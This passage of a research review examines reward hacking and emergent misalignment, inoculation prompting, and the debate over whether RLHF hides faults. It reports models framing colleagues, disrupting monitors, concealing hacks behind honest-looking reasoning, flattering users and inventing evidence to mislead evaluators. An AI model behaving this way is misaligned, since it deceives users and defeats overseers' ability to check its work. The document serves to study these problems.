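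When researchers reworded the training prompt to tell the model that the tricks were acceptable, it still learned to use them, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Rewording the prompt in this way is called inoculation prompting.

Bhalla and colleagues explain it by how much training still has to change. Suppose a model uses a trick in 1% of its answers under an ordinary prompt and in 40% under a prompt that allows it. To reach 80%, training has to make the trick 80 times as common in the first case but only twice as common in the second. The permissive prompt accounts for most of the behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less. When developers later remove the prompt, much of the behaviour should disappear.

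If this is right, the harmful practice is rewarding a model for hacking when the prompt doesn't permit it, and reward hacking alone does not cause the wider misbehaviour. This would be a strong result because the fix changed only the instructions and left the hacking in place.

Four months later, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the spread on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described three tricks and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 artificial documents that mentioned the tricks, then left the tricks out of the prompt. They also gave other models the same reinforcement learning on tasks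 where the tricks did not work, to separate the effect of hacking from the ordinary side effects of training.

The table shows how often the models misbehaved on four tests in the version with documents. The two runs of each model used different seeds.

| Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
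| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the misbehaviour occurred on a single test, where changing the seed moved the result by as much as 26 points. The researchers' overall scores for these runs, between 5.7% and 12.8%, equal the sum of the scores on four tests divided by six, apparently because two tests they had discarded as unsuitable still counted as zeros. Dividing by four gives about 9% to 19%.

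The 7-billion-parameter model had the highest score, but the increase was clearer for the 32-billion-parameter model, because the 7-billion-parameter comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour without any working tricks. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in this version. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, all four models learned to hack, and the wider misbehaviour rose significantly in three of them but fell in GPT-OSS-120B.

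In two of the four models, training on the documents about hacking raised the misbehaviour score before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Some of the apparent effect of hacking in the open models may therefore come from training on these documents.

Rewording the prompt did not clearly help. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, some discouraging hacking and others allowing or requesting it. The model learned to hack with all six, and soonest when the prompt asked for it. On the two tests with the most misbehaviour, the inoculation prompts gave the worst results, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But they did only one run per prompt. Every run also used a KL penalty, which later runs suggested may reduce the wider misbehaviour, so a better prompt may have had little to prevent.

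The penalty also seemed to make models more likely to write out an honest attempt at the problem and then hack anyway, so their reasoning no longer revealed the hacking. The researchers saw this in only a few runs and do not claim to have established the cause.

Bhalla and colleagues also had mixed results with inoculation prompting. It reduced traits they had planted in the training data, but did not consistently help when they tried to stop DPO from weakening a model's safeguards. It may work best when a short prompt can fully describe the unwanted behaviour, though none of these experiments tested that.

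The wider misbehaviour may have been weaker in the open models for several reasons. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge, because the original one often misclassified confused or evasive answers from small models as signs of bad intentions. Their models could also have memorised three tricks without learning anything more general about cheating. And open models may associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Anthropic's model Claude does. Anthropic has not published enough about its training for outsiders to test these explanations properly. For now, there is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but developers can't assume that it will, or that a reworded prompt will stop it.

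### Measuring what training selects for

All these investigations began after somebody noticed or suspected a problem. Some researchers are trying to calculate in advance which traits reinforcement learning will make more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this with an equation from population genetics. Let *p* be the share of answers that show a behaviour, and let *g* be how much higher those answers score on average than the others, in standard deviations of the scores within a group. With GRPO, answers that show the behaviour have an average advantage of *g*(1 − *p*), and the others −*gp*.

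Each batch pushes the model towards a kind of answer in proportion to how common it is and how large its advantage is. The log-odds of the behaviour, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), therefore grow at a rate of

*c* × [*p* × *g*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *gp*] = 2*cgp*(1 − *p*)

where *c* is a constant that depends on the training recipe. At *p* = 1%, the log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly than at *p* = 50%. With the same advantage, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%.

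In the equation, supervised fine-tuning largely determines how common a behaviour is when reinforcement learning begins, and the reward determines how strongly reinforcement learning favours it. Beam's developers fitted the constant to a single run and used it to predict how much the model would gain on different parts of the reward. They found that behaviour after supervised fine-tuning was a useful guide to behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that some behaviours became much more or less common in between. DeepMind's finding that supervised fine-tuning mattered most for Gemini therefore may not hold for every model.

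In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced trait selection decomposition, a broader framework developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It measures how much different training pressures raise or lower the trait rate, which is how often a model shows a given trait. The aim is to find the pressure that makes a bad trait more common, so that developers can change the cause instead of suppressing the trait. The researchers report that the framework held in tests on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

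More diverse training may favour reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn reward and doing it. *Physics of RL* argues this using a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A habit that earns reward in only one of ten environments is reinforced a tenth as much as reward-seeking, which is useful in all ten. In these calculations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate if the training was diverse enough. Golechha and colleagues suspect that something similar limited their experiment, and they propose repeating it with a far larger variety of tricks, which a model could not simply memorise.

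## The dispute over training on human approval

A developer can trace a fault to its cause only after somebody has noticed it. Some researchers think RLHF makes faults harder to notice and is therefore a mistake however it is configured. Others, including some of the people who developed it, think it was a useful step towards better methods.

### The case that RLHF hides problems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a well-known case against RLHF in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive powerful AI if this method works for AI too, so he focuses on how it could fail.

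Wentworth expects RLHF to fix some problems and leave the ones that people overlook, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to a person. He compares it to a software executive who pays programmers when fewer error messages reach the manager's dashboard. The programmers soon stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better but customers have as much trouble as before. The model needn't be clever or intend to deceive anyone for such problems to remain.

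In the weak version of the argument, training removes mainly the errors that raters notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, and raters would notice 60 of them. If training removes 54 of those 60 and none of the others, the model is better, but raters now notice only 6 of its 46 remaining errors, so a developer who relies on them will underestimate how much is wrong. In the strong version, training also rewards the model for making errors look right. If the errors that raters miss grew from 40 to 100, the model would be worse than before training, but raters would still notice only 6 errors. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons discusses theoretical work on how RLHF could lead to deception in systems already in use.

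Wentworth anticipated the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. He agrees that they do, but replies that the problems often come out only after a disaster, and that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century abilities. One reader objected that he had set up a false choice between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. The reader argued that trial and error might work for most problems and for many years, in which case a method that kept it working for longer would be valuable. Wentworth thinks companies will collect examples of bad behaviour and train their models out of it whether or not safety researchers work on RLHF.

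### An argument from conflict between AI systems

A forum post from September 2024, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, condemns RLHF mostly for a different reason. It predicts that AI will make conflict easier to wage, so that small groups, scammers and even software bugs become serious threats. It argues that an AI fighting another AI without restrictions would have to choose a final goal and pursue it by any available means, and that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to pursue this way. According to the post, RLHF would not help, because people would respond too slowly and could not judge actions designed to confuse an enemy.

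This would make RLHF useless in such a conflict, but not harmful. The post calls RLHF harmful because it speeds up development by making AI more useful, persuades people that alignment is manageable, and hides problems that researchers might otherwise study.

One commenter pointed out that the world already has conflicts between parties that don't pursue a single goal without limit, partly because others join forces against anyone who tries to dominate. The danger of such conflicts, the commenter added, is not an argument against RLHF in particular. Another doubted that RLHF's developers had ever meant it to give AI the right values. These objections are fair, but the complaints about speed, false confidence and hidden problems do concern RLHF itself, and one of its developers had already answered them.

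### The case that RLHF was a useful step

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and defended that work in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people would find it hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions, and a capable model might behave well until it could overpower its overseers. But the remedies that interested him, such as giving human judges AI assistants, also required training models on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so people could study those problems in real systems.

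Christiano accepted that RLHF doesn't remove bad behaviour that looks fine, but developers can still train models without it. They can also produce realistic examples of the problem by training a model to please a poorly informed judge and having a better-informed judge check the results. He doubted that avoiding RLHF would push companies towards deeper solutions, because he expected them to hide the same faults with cruder methods.

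Christiano also thought that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A commenter found this hard to believe because they credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's recent success and guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that other factors mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and made it much easier for people to try, and most people hadn't noticed how far models had already improved. He had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained on highly rated examples and its RLHF-trained successor.

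Christiano and the commenter disagreed less once they compared numbers. The commenter put total AI investment for the year at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of that. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had a way to measure the delay, and RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect.

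Christiano was more persuaded by the objection that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime, because much of the research meant to build on it did not work well with models as small as GPT-3. Some of those methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. This objection criticizes how the researchers spent their time and isn't evidence that RLHF makes models worse.

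Another commenter worried that RLHF unintentionally changes a model's picture of the world. Christiano answered that supervised fine-tuning caused almost all the changes the commenter had described. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning did later turn out to remove more variety than preference training.

### Whether approval and quality come apart

Wentworth and Christiano traced much of their disagreement to how easily people can check work they could not have done themselves. Wentworth asked readers to imagine all the ten-page research proposals that an evaluator would approve. He expected only a tiny share of them to be good, because being good is an extra requirement beyond looking good. Christiano objected that the argument would apply equally to proposals written by people, and to evaluators of any skill. He agreed that fooling someone is easier than doing good work when the evaluation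 is short, but he thought that with long evaluations and well-informed critics, good work would quickly become the easier way to win approval.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth used the things in his house as evidence for his side. He believes most of them have flaws that he didn't notice when he bought them and would have paid to avoid. A commenter reported the opposite, that studying popular products mostly revealed clever ideas they had missed. Wentworth called his claim very testable, but very costly to test.

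Experiments with raters test the question more directly. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that five leading assistants consistently flattered users, and examined whether human preference data was the cause. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) then measured whether RLHF made people approve more wrong answers.

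In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. One version was trained on a reward that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another on a reward that imitated general preferences between chatbots' answers. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because the evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

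| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that the last two columns would be comparable. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test that the evaluators devised.

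These results are weaker evidence for the strong version of Wentworth's argument than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on them and found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), that the training program had cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model saw none of the passage. Since neither the reward model nor the model being trained could usually tell which answer was right, training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

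They repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they hid the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the slight decline in the original experiment probably had another cause as well.

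Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors were more convincing. A model can become both more accurate and harder to check. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired experiment, while approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. For every 100 questions, people would approve about 24 wrong answers before training and about 20 afterwards. RLHF would have made the model safer to rely on, even though people would be more likely to approve any given error.

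*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team wrote that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check long documents. Their paper had mentioned neither choice, and one reader noted that later papers cited Wen's paper as a natural example of a model going wrong. The programming result is less doubtful. Although the software cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

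The reading results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what can happen when the grader can't check the answer. Wentworth expects that situation to become common as models take on harder work.

### Whether the harm would show in tests

Wentworth fears that a disaster could come before people see any sign of a problem. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users partly supports both sides, since it passed OpenAI's tests but users noticed the flattery within days.

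Some recent studies suggest that standard tests of preference data miss serious faults. In one experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts and chose the one they preferred. Wu then secretly swapped some of the choices, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In another experiment, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the usual accuracy measure, which is how often the model ranks two answers correctly.

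Randomly reversed labels can weaken a reward model's signal without lowering its accuracy. Many reward models learn to score answers so that the gap between two scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the better answer. If 90% of raters prefer it, the gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Reversing a sixth of the labels at random lowers the 90% to about 77% and the gap to 1.2. The gap is then only about half as large, but the better answer still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

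Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, but mistakes that raters share can point it in the wrong direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a test can't reveal a bias shared by the people who supplied the training data and those who supplied the test data. The paper is about raters under sustained strain and proposes a way to audit their effect, so it describes a risk more than a measured harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's ratings of identical content spanned the entire scale. It recommends asking the same rater twice, which would expose inconsistency but not a stable bias.

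In 2026 OpenAI examined training runs that had scored models' written reasoning by mistake and reported no clear damage in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. How much a null result like this shows, when the suspected harm is concealment, depends on how likely the test was to catch it. Let *s* be the chance that a test raises an alarm if the harm exists, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. A test that finds nothing changes the odds of harm as follows:

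odds after = odds before × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*)

Suppose harm and no harm seem equally likely at first, and *f* is 5%. If the test would catch 90% of real cases, finding nothing lowers the probability of harm from 50% to about 10%. If it would catch only 20%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 46%, which makes it very weak evidence against harm.

Researchers can estimate *s* by planting a known fault and checking whether the test finds it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Wen and colleagues adapted a method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal signals. The original method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is guessing, on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. The adapted version did little better than guessing on the model from Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

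Other tests try to reveal a hidden tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run sided with the grader more often. This run was not a test of RLHF in particular, but it shows that researchers can measure a model's tendency to please its grader without waiting for the model to fool one.

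### What developers would do instead

Removing RLHF only makes sense as a test if the researcher states what replaces it. Wentworth and Christiano both expect companies to train away the faults they can see, with or without RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning still depends on someone choosing examples that look good, and that person could overlook the same errors. DPO also learns from raters' preferences. Christiano thought RLHF was probably no less safe than imitation for equally useful models, though he was unsure and wanted experiments.

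Training can reward correct answers directly instead of relying on a rater's judgment. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Such rewards suit mathematics and programming, but no program can reliably check a policy proposal or advice about a quarrel.

Developers are also replacing human raters with language models. Wu tested fifteen of these models as judges to see whether they would detect that someone had swapped their choices. They nearly always did when their earlier reasoning was still in the context, but in some tests they missed more than half of the swaps once it was removed. Nearly all of them accepted the swap under explicit social pressure. A model judge trained on human preferences could also pass on the raters' blind spots, and their origin would be harder to trace with no person involved.

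Christiano preferred to keep human judges and help them. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, argues for this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person may struggle to find a bug in a large program, but can more easily check one that another model has pointed out. This works only if that model points out the errors that matter. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies had tested such help on subtle and misleading errors.

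### Results that would move each side

Researchers could usefully compare RLHF with the best available alternative by training copies of the same model with each method, at several model sizes, on tasks that are hard for ordinary raters but that experts can check given enough time. Raters with limited time would judge the answers, and the researchers would count how many wrong answers the raters approved per 100 questions.

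If RLHF lowered that count, and kept doing so as models grew and tasks became harder, the strong version of Wentworth's argument would be much less convincing. The weak version could still hold, because the remaining errors might be harder to notice, but it would be less convincing if other tests regularly found those errors before release.

If the count rose with model size even when raters had good AI assistance, that would weaken Christiano's defence, which assumes that better evaluation can keep up for long enough to be useful. He wrote that if the whole approach were unworkable, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF. Neither result would do much to change the mind of someone persuaded by the 2024 post's argument about conflict, who would need evidence on whether AI systems can fight each other without abandoning all restraint.

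Researchers could first run a smaller experiment that shows the repaired reading model's answers to human evaluators, which nobody has done yet. Wen and colleagues' original human study took 150 hours, and each of Chandna and colleagues' training runs took about three days on eight processors.
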